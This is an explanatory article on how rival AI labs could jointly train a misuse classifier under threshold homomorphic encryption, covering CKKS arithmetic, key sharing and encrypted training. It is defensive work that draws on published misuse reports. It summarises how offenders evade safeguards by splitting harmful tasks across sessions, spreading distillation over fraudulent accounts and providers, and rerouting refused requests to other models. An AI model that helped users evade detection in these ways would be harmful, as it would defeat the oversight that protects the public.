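# Training a shared misuse classifier across AI labs with threshold homomorphic encryption

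## Why would rival AI labs want to train one misuse classifier?

Threshold homomorphic encryption lets several organisations compute on their combined data while the data stay encrypted. Each organisation holds one piece of the secret key, and a set number of them must cooperate before anyone can read a result. Companies that develop AI models and serve them to users ("labs") each try to catch people who use the models for fraud, hacking, propaganda or weapons work. The encryption could in principle let them train a single misuse detector on all their records without any lab showing its records to a competitor. This is worth the trouble only if a detector can learn something from the combined records that it could not learn from any one lab's records.

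### What a misuse classifier learns from user logs

User logs are a lab's stored records of prompts, answers and account activity. Account activity can matter as much as the text. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, traced fraudulent accounts to their owners using IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and the timing of requests.

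Users' conversations are as private as anything a company holds. Some Chinese labs have passed their own users' conversations on to Claude, and these contained names, email addresses, company data and, in one case, live credentials for a Russian government database, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Logs are also incomplete, because some customers use a service with "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps no record of the content. A few of the offenders in Anthropic's report chose such a service for that reason.

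A misuse classifier is a model that labels a message, a conversation or an account by the kind of harmful use it shows, if any. A lab can use the label to block an answer or to start an investigation. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier for biology blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways relevant to how it spreads and evades immunity. Investigators followed up and found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers from countries where Anthropic does not sell access.

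Training such a classifier means feeding it examples with known labels and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its labels match. Developers rarely start from nothing. They take a backbone, a large network that someone has already trained on general text, and keep it fixed. The backbone turns each text into a list of numbers $x$, called features. On top sits a small final layer, the classifier head, which gives each class $k$ a score

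$$s_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k,$$

and training adjusts only the $w_k$ and $b_k$. With 4,096 features and ten classes that comes to 40,970 numbers, while the backbone may have billions.

If the head alone is too weak, the labs can use a low-rank adapter, which freezes a weight matrix $W$ in the backbone and trains two thin matrices whose product $BA$ is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. The size matters because arithmetic on encrypted numbers is far slower than ordinary arithmetic.

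Federated learning is the usual way to train one model on data held in different places. Each participant uses its own logs to compute changes to the shared model and sends only those changes to a coordinator, which averages them. The changes can still reveal information about the logs, which is the reason to add encryption.

A misuse classifier needs labelled examples, and confirmed cases of serious misuse are scarce. Anthropic based a study of malicious cyber activity on 832 accounts it had banned in the year to March 2026. OpenAI reported disrupting just over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's September report describes six weapons cases and five biological ones. These figures are not totals, because the companies choose which cases to publish, but a single lab may well have dozens of confirmed examples of the gravest kinds of misuse rather than thousands.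 That scarcity would make pooling attractive even if no offender ever used more than one lab.

### Evidence that each lab sees only part of an operation

Offenders often use more than one lab's models, and even within a single lab, how a defender divides the record of requests makes a large difference. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, studied people who split a harmful task into requests that look innocent one at a time. Across nine models and two harmful tasks, 18.7% of attempts produced at least half of the harmful result when the whole task arrived in one prompt, compared with 37.4% when the parts arrived in separate sessions. Two of the models did not show this effect.

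They then compared detectors on 336 test scenarios. A detector that judged each session alone caught 44.6% of the attacks, while their own design, Magnet, caught 75.0%. For each session, a language model goes through an expert-written list of capabilities and marks the ones the answers supplied, producing a string of zeros and ones. Magnet combines the strings from a user's sessions, keeping every mark, and flags the user when the marks cover enough of the ingredients of any known attack. Harmless sessions add no marks, so an offender gains little by hiding harmful sessions among them.

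A third detector, which kept only the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history, caught 72.0%. So most of the gain came from looking across sessions rather than from the checklist. False alarms hardly rose. The session-by-session detector's flags were right 96.2% of the time, and Magnet's were right about 95% of the time, judging by its published scores.

Applying findings about sessions to labs is an extrapolation. Isak and Dressman linked all activity to one user ID and one family of models, and assumed that the offender does not adapt. They left for future work the case of an offender who sends each part of a task to the model least likely to detect it. A lab that sees a third of the sessions probably does worse than one that sees them all, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

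Most of the evidence on activity across labs comes from a different offence, distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Labs routinely do this with their own models, but competitors also do it covertly with models they don't own. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller network ran over 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. A typical prompt asked for careful data analysis with the reasoning shown, and looked harmless. The campaign was detectable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on that prompt. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic attribute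 the campaigns.

Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, about nine times the February total for all three labs. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI described an effort that began in early July to extract its models' protected reasoning.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They named six companies and four families of targeted models: Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the agencies, the companies deliberately spread their operations over several providers, platforms and access routes "to avoid single-point detection". The agencies urged US labs to correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the resellers that bundle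 access to many models. In one case from Anthropic's report, the Chinese lab Zhipu gave hacking puzzles to another US lab's top model, collected the solutions and had Claude grade them, so neither US lab had the whole campaign in its logs.

Copying a model's abilities is different from using a model to hurt someone, however. Distillers need answers in bulk, which makes them detectable, while a propagandist may need only a few hundred posts. The evidence on harmful use now includes a fair number of individual cases, but no overall counts.

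OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that the actors it banned increasingly appeared to use several models. It credited Anthropic's public report on one influence operation for the discovery that the operation was the work of an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. A tip from OpenAI also led Anthropic to an account in Kenya that produced political posts in batches of 50, written to pass as spontaneous opinion.

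The most instructive case may be a network of over 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. In two weeks of April 2026, the apps used more than 4,700 invented personas to talk to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the personas' messages, a small model from another company suggested replies for hired workers to send, and an image model made the pictures. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play product. No single exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money, so a classifier that reads one conversation at a time would have had little evidence of misuse at any of the companies.

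Refusals also push activity from one lab to another. The operator of the biology platform built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. In cases like these, the lab that refuses may have the clearest statement of what the user wanted, while the company whose model does the work may see a milder request, or the same request without the history behind it.

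These cases are limited evidence. The labs choose which ones to report, and no lab has published an estimate of what share of its offenders also use a competitor. Some of the displaced activity also moves to locally run models, which leave no logs with any lab, so pooling the labs' logs would not capture it. The Chinese operation used models that its staff ran on their own machines, and a surveillance system that a consultant built with Claude's help for Mali's intelligence service also runs on local models.

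Joint training would also help with only part of what remains. Each lab would run the trained classifier on its own traffic, where it could recognise a pattern that only another lab had seen before, such as the standing instructions behind the dating personas. But neither lab would learn from it that the same person has accounts with both. To find that out, the labs would have to compare identifiers such as payment details or IP addresses, which is a different computation. The three agencies that called for correlating activity across providers were largely asking for this comparison, so their call supports joint training less directly than it might seem to.

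### What the labs already exchange

Labs do share information now, chiefly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers that dates from July 2023. In March 2025 all its member firms signed a voluntary agreement, which the Forum described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Only members take part, and the agreement covers risks to national security and public safety, in particular chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum's page *FMF Information Sharing* still lists the three original categories:

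| Category | Examples the Forum gives |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), adversarial inputs, data poisoning |
| Threats | potential threat actors, routes of attack, cyber-threat indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | model abilities related to weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking or autonomy |

In this scheme, "threats" means only attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate one. A distillation campaign through fake accounts plausibly fits that definition. Influence operations and romance scams run with a paid subscription do not obviously fit any of the scheme's three categories.

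In February 2026 the Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier model developers. It does not list raw user logs among the things shared, and members are unlikely to share them given the Forum's stated concern for intellectual property and antitrust compliance.

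Labs also deal with each other directly. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators, such as domain names, server addresses and email accounts, to other labs, cloud providers and authorities. OpenAI says it shares them with industry partners. These indicators are easy to send and reveal little about ordinary users, but they quickly become outdated. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology platform in May 2026, the operator returned within days and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. Offenders can change a name or address more easily than they can change what they ask for, and a classifier can learn to recognize those requests. This seems the best argument for sharing a classifier as well as indicators.

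Labs have strong reasons not to pool their logs, which would be the obvious way to build a shared classifier. The logs contain users' private information and millions of prompts paired with the lab's own model's answers, the same material that distillers set up fake accounts to collect. A lab that gave its logs to a rival would be handing over training data for a competing model. A method that extracted only a classifier from the logs would therefore address both the privacy and the commercial concerns.

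As of early December 2026, no lab, research group or government body appears to have published a proposal for a misuse classifier that several labs train together on encrypted logs, and none is known to have deployed one. Labs may have discussed the idea privately. Without a trial, estimates of such a classifier's cost and performance have to come from encrypted training on other kinds of data.

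## How can a group compute on data that none of its members can read?

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers that it holds only in scrambled form, as ciphertexts. The result is also a ciphertext. Ordinarily, one party has the secret key and can read everything. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) points out this weakness in its own first analysis of lymphoma data from several sites, where the coordinator held the key and could in principle have decrypted each site's contribution before adding them up.

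The threshold version removes that party by splitting the key among the members. Each member's piece is called a key share, and a group of members large enough to decrypt together is called a quorum. The scheme most used for machine learning is CKKS, named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. A toy version simple enough to check with a calculator has most of its parts.

### A toy example with three parties

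All arithmetic in the toy is modulo 10,007, which means that only the remainder after division by 10,007 counts. Parties A, B and C hold the key shares 3, 5 and −2. The secret key is the sum, $s = 6$, but nobody ever adds the shares up. To encrypt a number, a party multiplies it by a scale of 100, which keeps two decimal places, and hides the result in a pair $(c_0, c_1)$ such that

$$c_0 + c_1 \cdot s \approx 100 \times \text{message} \pmod{10007}.$$

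Here $c_1$ is random, and $c_0$ is chosen so that the equation holds except for a small deliberate error. For example, (6606, 1234) is one encryption of 40. With the key, 6606 + 1234 × 6 = 14,010, which leaves a remainder of 4003, or 40.03. An encryption of 25 is (505, 2000), which decrypts to 2498, or 24.98.

Anyone can add the two pairs without the key, which gives (7111, 3234). To read the total, the group needs 7111 + 3234 × 6, although nobody knows the 6. So each party multiplies 3234 by its own key share, adds a little noise and publishes the result:

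| Party | Key share | 3234 × share (mod 10,007) | Noise | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9702 | +2 | 9704 |
| B | 5 | 6163 | −3 | 6160 |
| C | −2 | 3539 | +1 | 3540 |

The three published numbers and 7111 add up to 26,515, which leaves a remainder of 6501. Dividing by the scale gives 65.01. The noise in this example cancels exactly. If it had added up to 4, the answer would have been 65.05.

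A and B cannot finish without C. When they combine their two numbers with 7111, they get 2961, or 29.61, which is off by the amount C would have contributed. If C's share were 1, the total would be 61.95, and if it were 3, the total would be 26.56. Because 10,007 is prime, every possible total matches some value of C's share, so A and B cannot tell which total is right unless they can guess that share.

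When all three cooperate, they learn the total, and whoever supplied the 40 can subtract it to find the 25. No encryption scheme can prevent this. The scheme guarantees that the parties learn nothing beyond what follows from the result and their own inputs.

The noise is meant to protect the key shares. Without it, A would publish 9702, and dividing by 3234 would give A's share exactly. The noise doesn't help much in this toy example, because 9704 divided by 3234 is still about 3, and an attacker could simply try all 10,007 possible keys. A secure version replaces the single numbers with much larger objects.

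### What makes the real scheme hard to break

The security depends on the difficulty of a problem called ring learning with errors. A computer can solve thousands of exact linear equations in thousands of unknowns by elimination, the method taught in school. But if each equation is off by a small random amount, elimination adds up the errors until they obscure the answer, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve the equations. Cryptographers widely believe that quantum computers would not help either.

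The "ring" version packs these equations into polynomials, which makes them faster to handle. Each number in the toy example becomes a polynomial with $n$ coefficients, which are remainders modulo a very large number $q$. Replacing $X^n$ with −1 in products keeps them from growing longer. The secret $s$ has coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, and the error $e$ has small random coefficients. The assumption is that, given a random polynomial $a$, nobody can efficiently tell $s a + e$ from another random polynomial. *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors* (Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, 2021) used 8,192 to 32,768 coefficients, with a $q$ of 218 to 880 bits. At those sizes, the best known attacks would take around $2^{128}$ steps.

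The same assumption lets people encrypt without knowing $s$. The public key is a pair $(p_0, p_1)$, where $p_1$ is random and $p_0 = -s p_1 + e$. To encrypt a message $m$ at scale $\Delta$ (100 in the toy), a party picks a small random polynomial $u$ and two small errors, and computes

$$c_0 = \Delta m + u p_0 + e_0, \qquad c_1 = u p_1 + e_1.$$

With the secret key, the large random terms cancel:

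$$c_0 + c_1 s = \Delta m + (u e + e_0 + s e_1).$$

The bracket contains only products and sums of small polynomials, so it stays small compared with $\Delta m$. It corresponds to the stray 3 in 4003.

### Arithmetic on ciphertexts

Addition works as in the toy, part by part, and the errors add up too. Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder. If the second one is $(d_0, d_1)$, the product of the two decryption formulas is

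$$c_0 d_0 + (c_0 d_1 + c_1 d_0)\,s + c_1 d_1\,s^2.$$

The result has three parts, and decrypting it requires $s^2$ as well as $s$. Further multiplications would add more parts. Relinearisation brings the ciphertext back to two parts, using a public relinearisation key that is in effect an encryption of $s^2$ under $s$. Multiplying this key by the third part gives an ordinary ciphertext of the third part times $s^2$, which the server adds to the other two parts. The third part can have coefficients as large as $q$, and multiplying the noise in the key by numbers of that size would make the noise too large for correct decryption. The software therefore splits the third part into small digits and uses a separate piece of the key for each digit.

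CKKS packs up to $n/2$ real numbers into each ciphertext, in positions called slots, because using such a large ciphertext for a single number would be wasteful. It encodes the numbers as a polynomial's values at fixed points. Multiplying two polynomials also multiplies their values at each point, so one ciphertext multiplication multiplies thousands of pairs of numbers at once. A polynomial with 32,768 coefficients provides 16,384 slots, so the 40,970 trainable numbers of the ten-class head described earlier would fit into three ciphertexts.

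The drawback of packing is that numbers in different slots do not mix by themselves. A classifier score $w \cdot x$ is the sum of all the products $w_i x_i$, which sit in different slots. Rotation solves this by shifting every number along by a chosen distance. With four slots holding $(a, b, c, d)$, rotating by two and adding the result to the original gives $(a{+}c,\, b{+}d,\, a{+}c,\, b{+}d)$. Rotating that by one and adding again puts the full sum in every slot. For 4,096 features, this method takes 12 rotations rather than 4,095.

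A rotation leaves the ciphertext encrypted under a shuffled version of the secret key, and a public rotation key converts it back to one under the original key. Each rotation key works for only one distance. A single key for one-slot shifts would be enough in theory, but the server would have to make long shifts one slot at a time. The relinearisation and rotation keys are together called the evaluation keys.

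### Levels and why they run out

Multiplication also increases the scale. In the toy, 40 and 25 appear as 4000 and 2500, and their product is 10 million, which is 1000 at a scale of 10,000 instead of 100. This product also far exceeds the toy's modulus. To bring the scale back down, CKKS divides the ciphertext after each multiplication, a step called rescaling. The modulus is a product of primes, $Q_L = q_0 q_1 \cdots q_L$, and each rescaling divides by one of the primes and removes it from the modulus. A fresh ciphertext therefore allows only a limited number of successive multiplications, each of which uses up one level.

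A longer modulus allows more levels, but it also weakens the encryption unless $n$ grows with it, and a larger $n$ makes every operation slower. Mouchet and colleagues paired a modulus of 438 binary digits with 16,384 coefficients. If each level takes 40 of those digits, the modulus allows at most ten multiplications in a row. The limit applies to the longest chain of multiplications, not the total number. For example, multiplying eight numbers in pairs, then multiplying the products in pairs until one remains, takes seven multiplications but only three levels.

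When the levels run out, the ciphertext needs a refresh. One server can do this alone by bootstrapping, which means running the decryption formula on encrypted data. This requires no messages between the parties, but it needs heavy computation and many rotation keys. The holders of the key shares can instead refresh the ciphertext together, which takes little computing time but requires them to be online.

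### Why CKKS suits machine learning

The main alternative to CKKS is BFV, an exact scheme that works on whole numbers. BFV would round the toy example's 65.01 to 65, which is the right answer. CKKS leaves the error in and treats it like the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. This has consequences for security, but the tradeoff is usually worthwhile for machine learning, because weights and features are decimal numbers and training tolerates small inaccuracies. BFV has to encode decimals as scaled-up whole numbers, which grow with each multiplication until they exceed the available range. CKKS brings them back down by rescaling.

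The errors can be tiny. When *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* repeated its lymphoma analysis with a key split among three sites, every coefficient of the survival model came within $1.73 \times 10^{-12}$ of its value in the same computation without encryption. That was an easy case because the encrypted part was mostly adding up the sites' contributions. Error can build up more over long chains of multiplications.

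Addition and multiplication can only produce polynomials, so encrypted computation has trouble with the many machine learning steps that are not polynomials, such as division, comparison, and the sigmoid and softmax functions that turn scores into probabilities. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026), which describes a system for training a shared classifier head, notes that a server working on ciphertexts cannot inspect, compare or branch on a value. It therefore cannot check which of two scores is larger and act on the result, as a program on ordinary data can.

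The server can approximate the comparison. Take the difference $x$ between two scores, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The polynomial $(3x - x^3)/2$ pushes positive numbers towards 1 and negative ones towards −1, so applying it repeatedly gives an encrypted result that indicates which score was larger. Starting from 0.5, four applications give 0.999. Starting from 0.01, it takes fourteen. Each application uses two levels, so the first case needs 8 levels and the second needs 28. Because the difference is encrypted, the server can't tell which case it has and must always run the longer version. Cryptographers have better polynomials, but these also need more levels the closer the two values may be. Picking the highest of ten class scores takes several such comparisons.

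Designers of encrypted training systems have responded in two ways. *Poseidon* (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) keeps a whole neural network encrypted during training. It replaces the network's non-polynomial functions with polynomial approximations, and the parties refresh ciphertexts as training proceeds. Kanpak and colleagues judged that gradient steps and softmax would need too many refreshes at the scale they wanted, so in their system each participant trains on its own unencrypted data and encrypts only the result.

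### How the group makes and uses a key that nobody holds

Everything so far works the same way whether one person holds $s$ or nobody does. Only the steps that need the secret key are different. Mouchet and colleagues replaced each of these steps with a short protocol among the parties. They wrote the protocols for BFV, but the same ideas also work for CKKS, and they released both versions in the open-source library Lattigo.

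To start, each party $i$ picks its own small random key share $s_i$ and tells nobody. The secret key is $s = s_1 + \dots + s_N$, where $N$ is the number of parties. To make the public key, the parties agree on a random polynomial $p_1$, and each publishes

$$p_{0,i} = -s_i\, p_1 + e_i.$$

These contributions look random to everyone else under the ring learning-with-errors assumption. Their sum is $-s p_1$ plus a small error, which is the form of an ordinary public key. The parties generate this key in one round of messages, and any party can then encrypt data in the usual way.

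The relinearisation key is harder to generate because it has to contain $s^2$, which includes products such as $s_1 s_2$ that no single party can compute. In the first of two rounds, each party publishes its key share under a random mask, and the sum of these messages is a masked version of the whole key $s$. In the second, each party multiplies that sum by its own share and publishes the result with fresh noise. When the parties add up these results, the masks combine so that an encryption of $s^2$ remains. Rotation keys need only one round each and are generated in nearly the same way as the public key.

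These protocols assume that everyone follows the instructions. Urban and Rambaud write in *Robust Multiparty Computation from Threshold Encryption Based on RLWE* that all earlier ways of generating a common relinearisation key could fail as soon as one party deviated. A lab could therefore sabotage the set-up, although the other labs would at least notice the failure before they had encrypted anything.

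Once the keys exist, the group can reuse them for any number of computations. Each party encrypts its data and sends the ciphertexts to whoever does the computing. This can be one of the parties or an outside cloud company, since the arithmetic needs only the public keys. The parties can then go offline until the group needs a refresh or a decryption.

Collective decryption is the step from the toy. Each party publishes

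$$h_i = s_i\, c_1 + e_i,$$

and $c_0$ plus the sum of the $h_i$ gives the scaled message with some noise. The $e_i$ here has a special job and a special name, smudging noise. The final result carries traces of the errors from earlier steps, and these can reveal something about the key, so the smudging noise has to be much larger than those errors to hide them.

If the parties send their decryption shares $h_i$ unencrypted, anyone who collects them can read the result. For this reason, *Secure Inference for Vertically Partitioned Data Using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Chen, Ju and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a key switch, which turns a ciphertext under the shared key into one that a chosen party can read. Each party in effect encrypts its decryption share under the receiver's public key before sending it, and the encrypted shares add up to a ciphertext that only the receiver can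 open. A lab that ran a user's conversation through a shared classifier could receive the label this way without revealing it to its competitors. A key switch can also move data to a new group's key when a member joins.

In a collective refresh, the parties decrypt a masked version of the message and encrypt it again. Each party picks a random mask $M_i$, subtracts it from its decryption share, and publishes a contribution to a fresh encryption of the same mask. Combining the decryption shares reveals the message minus all the masks. If the message is 65 and the masks are 10, 30 and 7, everyone sees 18. The group puts the 18 into a new ciphertext with its full budget of levels and adds the encrypted masks, which restores an encryption of 65. As long as one party keeps its mask secret and draws it from a wide enough range, the visible number reveals nothing useful about the message. The refresh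 takes a single round of messages. In a test that multiplied vectors from 1,024 parties, it used four to five times fewer resources than choosing larger parameters to avoid the refresh.

### How many parties have to take part

In the scheme of Mouchet and colleagues, decryption requires every party's key share. Even if all parties but one pool their shares, they cannot decrypt the last party's data. But if one party leaves or its servers fail, the others cannot decrypt anything.

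*An Efficient Threshold Access-Structure for RLWE-Based Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux, 2023) extends the scheme so that any $t$ of the $N$ parties can decrypt. It uses Shamir's method of hiding a secret in a polynomial. In the toy example, each party hides its key share this way, and a quorum of two makes the polynomials straight lines. A picks a random slope of 4 and forms the line $3 + 4x$, which equals A's key share at $x = 0$. B picks $5 + 9x$ and C picks $-2 - 2x$. A, B and C have the positions $x$ = 1, 2 and 3, and each privately sends every other party the value of its line at that party's position.

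Each party then adds the values at its own position. A gets 7 + 14 − 4 = 17, B gets 28 and C gets 39. These are three points on the line $6 + 11x$, whose value at $x = 0$ is the secret key. Any two points determine the line, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. If A and B are online, A multiplies 17 by 2 and B multiplies 28 by −1. The results, 34 and −28, add up to 6, so A and B can use them as key shares and decrypt as before. B and C would multiply their values by 3 and −2, and the results would also add up to 6. Nobody has to reconstruct the key or the missing party's share.

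The extension requires one more round of messages over private channels during set-up and adds very little overhead afterwards. If a party drops out halfway through a decryption, the remaining parties should add a fresh encryption of zero to the ciphertext before they try again, because two noisy answers about the same ciphertext leak information.

Competing companies face a trade-off in choosing the quorum $t$. If three labs set a quorum of two, any two of them could secretly decrypt the third's data. A quorum of three prevents this, but it gives each lab a veto over every decryption and the power to lock everyone out of the finished classifier. Rivals that don't trust each other would probably still insist on the veto. Kanpak and colleagues' design allows any quorum of at least two, but the version they implemented and measured requires all the parties.

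### Threshold and multi-key schemes

Members of a threshold scheme must set up the shared key before they encrypt anything. Multi-key schemes avoid that step by having each party encrypt under its own key. The server then combines ciphertexts under different keys as needed. In the design that *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025) reviews, each key holder partly decrypts the result, and a final step merges these partial decryptions to make it readable.

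The flexibility makes ciphertexts larger and computation slower. In the multi-key scheme that Mouchet and colleagues compared with their own, ciphertext size and rotation time grow in proportion to the number of parties, and multiplication time grows with the square of that number. In their threshold scheme, none of these depends on the number of parties. The difference would be bearable with three or four labs, but they would gain little from the flexibility because they would know from the start who was taking part.

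Multi-key encryption becomes more attractive if outsiders will use the classifier later. *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (Aloufi and Hu, 2019) proposed combining it with threshold encryption. The model owners share one threshold key, and the server extends a ciphertext to include the key of whichever client sends a query. The ciphertext then involves two keys however many owners there are, and the owners need not set up a new joint key for each client. A group of labs could in principle use this scheme to serve a cloud provider or a government agency without making it a member.

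A simpler design may be enough if the labs only want to average their separately trained models. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) describes a method in which each participant encrypts its update under its own secret key, with no collective public key. The participants still decrypt the average together, and the ciphertexts are considerably smaller because the method does not need very large smudging noise. It can only compute averages, so it would suit federated learning but not training in which the model's weights stay encrypted.

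## How is a classifier trained under a shared key?

Labs that share a key can choose how much of the training to encrypt, and this choice determines who can ever read the classifier. They can train separately and encrypt only the averaging of their models, keep the model encrypted through every training step, or train separately and merge the finished models once.

| Design | What runs on encrypted numbers | Who can read the classifier |
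|---|---|---|
| Encrypted averaging | adding up the labs' models, every round | every lab, after every round |
| Fully encrypted training | every training step and every later query | nobody, unless a quorum decrypts it |
| One encrypted merge | a single combination of the labs' models, then every query | nobody, unless a quorum decrypts it |

A lab that can read the weights can run the classifier on its own traffic at normal speed and study the classifier's mistakes. It can also search the weights for traces of its rivals' logs.

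### Averaging the labs' models

Encrypted averaging is federated learning with encryption added. The labs start from the same classifier head, and in each round every lab trains it further on its own logs. Each lab encrypts its new weights under the shared public key and sends them to a server. The server adds the ciphertexts and multiplies the sum by $1/N$ for $N$ labs, which uses one level. The labs then decrypt the average together and start the next round from it.

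Each lab trains on unencrypted numbers, so it can compute softmax and other non-polynomial functions directly. The labs can use the same summing step to prepare their data. In an example from *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, each site encrypts the sum and the sum of squares of every feature. The group decrypts only the totals, and every site then rescales its data with the common mean and spread.

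The server learns nothing from the ciphertexts, but the labs learn the average of their weights. With two labs, each can recover the other's model by subtracting its own weights from the total, as in the toy example. With three labs, two would have to cooperate to recover the third's model.

Repeating the exchange makes the leak worse. Kanpak and colleagues cite an attack that tracked one participant's updates across rounds to infer which records were in its training data. It found 25.3% of those records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of others. A single snapshot yielded only 0.18%. Averaging hides the individual updates unless all the other labs collude, so the 25.3% figure is closer to a worst case than to what a lab should expect.

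The average itself can still leak information, and Morona-Mínguez and colleagues note that protecting it usually takes an extra measure, such as random noise that each participant adds before encrypting. According to *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), the small amount of noise that CKKS leaves in the result also adds some privacy.

The published system closest to misuse detection is probably the one in *SplitML* (2025). It is for companies that want to detect network intrusions from their security logs without showing one another the logs. They average only the first layers of their neural networks and keep the later layers private, so each company can adapt the detector to its own systems. The server combines the partial decryptions, so it can read the shared layers too.

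When a company's detector is unsure about a log entry, the company can run the entry through the shared layers, encrypt the result under its own key and send it to the other companies. They run the encrypted result through their private layers and return encrypted answers, and the first company takes a majority vote.

### Encrypting only part of each update

If the labs want to share an adapter as well as a head, the server has to average the adapters' products. An adapter is a product of two thin matrices, $BA$, and averaging the $B$s and the $A$s separately gives the wrong product. For example, using single numbers instead of matrices, one lab might have $B = 1$ and $A = 3$, and another $B = 3$ and $A = 1$. Both adapters change the weight by 3, but the average $B$ times the average $A$ is 2 × 2 = 4.

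*SHE-LoRA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this while encrypting only part of each adapter. Each participant scores the columns of its matrix $A$. A column scores highly if both its weights and the data that pass through it are large. The participants send these scores to the server under an encryption that reveals their order but not their size, and the server picks a common set of columns to encrypt.

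The participants encrypt those columns with CKKS and send the rest of the adapter unencrypted. They encrypt whole columns because a single encrypted entry in $A$ would make a whole column of $BA$ encrypted anyway. The server multiplies each participant's $B$ by that participant's $A$, then averages the encrypted and unencrypted columns separately. Each participant then decrypts the result and splits it back into two thin matrices.

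Liu and colleagues tested the method on BERT-Large and on a language model with three billion parameters. It performed about as well as training without protection. The attacks they tried recovered no training text when each update covered at least eight examples. On a model with 70 billion parameters, each participant encrypted only 0.125% of the parameters, which keeps the overhead low.

However, rival labs could not use this method as it stands. All participants have the same secret key, so the method is safe only if none of them colludes with the server. Liu and colleagues mention encryption under several keys as a possible extension. Their scores also measure how much a column matters to the model, which they take as a sign of how much it could reveal. A low-scoring column may still reveal sensitive information, and the server can read all of these columns.

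### Keeping the model encrypted during training

In fully encrypted training, the weights stay encrypted throughout. *Scalable Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning* (Froelicher et al., 2020) presents SPINDLE, a system that trains generalised linear models this way. These models include logistic regression, and a classifier head on a frozen backbone is a form of logistic regression, so SPINDLE is closer to what the labs would need than its age suggests.

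For a single class, one training step looks like this:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bigl(y_i - \sigma(w\cdot x_i)\bigr)\,x_i .$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of features of example $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the example belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, $B$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. The bracket is the classifier's error on the example, so the step moves the weights to reduce it.

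Each lab knows its own $x_i$ and $y_i$, and only $w$ is encrypted. A lab can therefore compute its part of the sum on its own machines, without sending its logs to anyone, even as ciphertexts. The labs then add up their encrypted parts.

Everything in the formula is addition and multiplication except $\sigma$, which needs a polynomial in its place. A simple choice is

$$\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{z}{4} - \tfrac{z^3}{48}.$$

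At $z = 1$ this gives 0.729, close to the true value of 0.731. At $z = 4$ it gives 0.167 when the true value is 0.982, so training would treat a confident, correct prediction as badly wrong. Nobody would notice the error because $z$ is encrypted.

Sav and colleagues extended SPINDLE to neural networks with several layers in POSEIDON. They fit each polynomial to a chosen interval, which spreads the error more evenly, but the polynomial still fails outside that interval. To keep the values inside it, they standardise the data, choose small starting weights and, where necessary, update the weights in smaller steps. Their networks also use averages where ordinary image networks often take a maximum, because finding a maximum takes too much computation on ciphertexts.

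Before training, the parties agree on the shape of the network, the polynomials, the step size and the number of rounds. One party encrypts the starting weights. In each round, it sends the encrypted weights to the others. Every party runs a batch of its own examples through the network, then computes the gradients backward, layer by layer. The parties sum the encrypted gradients, and the first party uses the total to update the weights.

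Training this way uses many levels. By Sav and colleagues' worst-case count, a layer with degree-three polynomials uses four levels in the forward pass and five in the backward pass. A three-layer network would use 27 levels in one forward and backward pass, while a fresh ciphertext in their experiments had six. The parties therefore have to refresh ciphertexts together throughout training.

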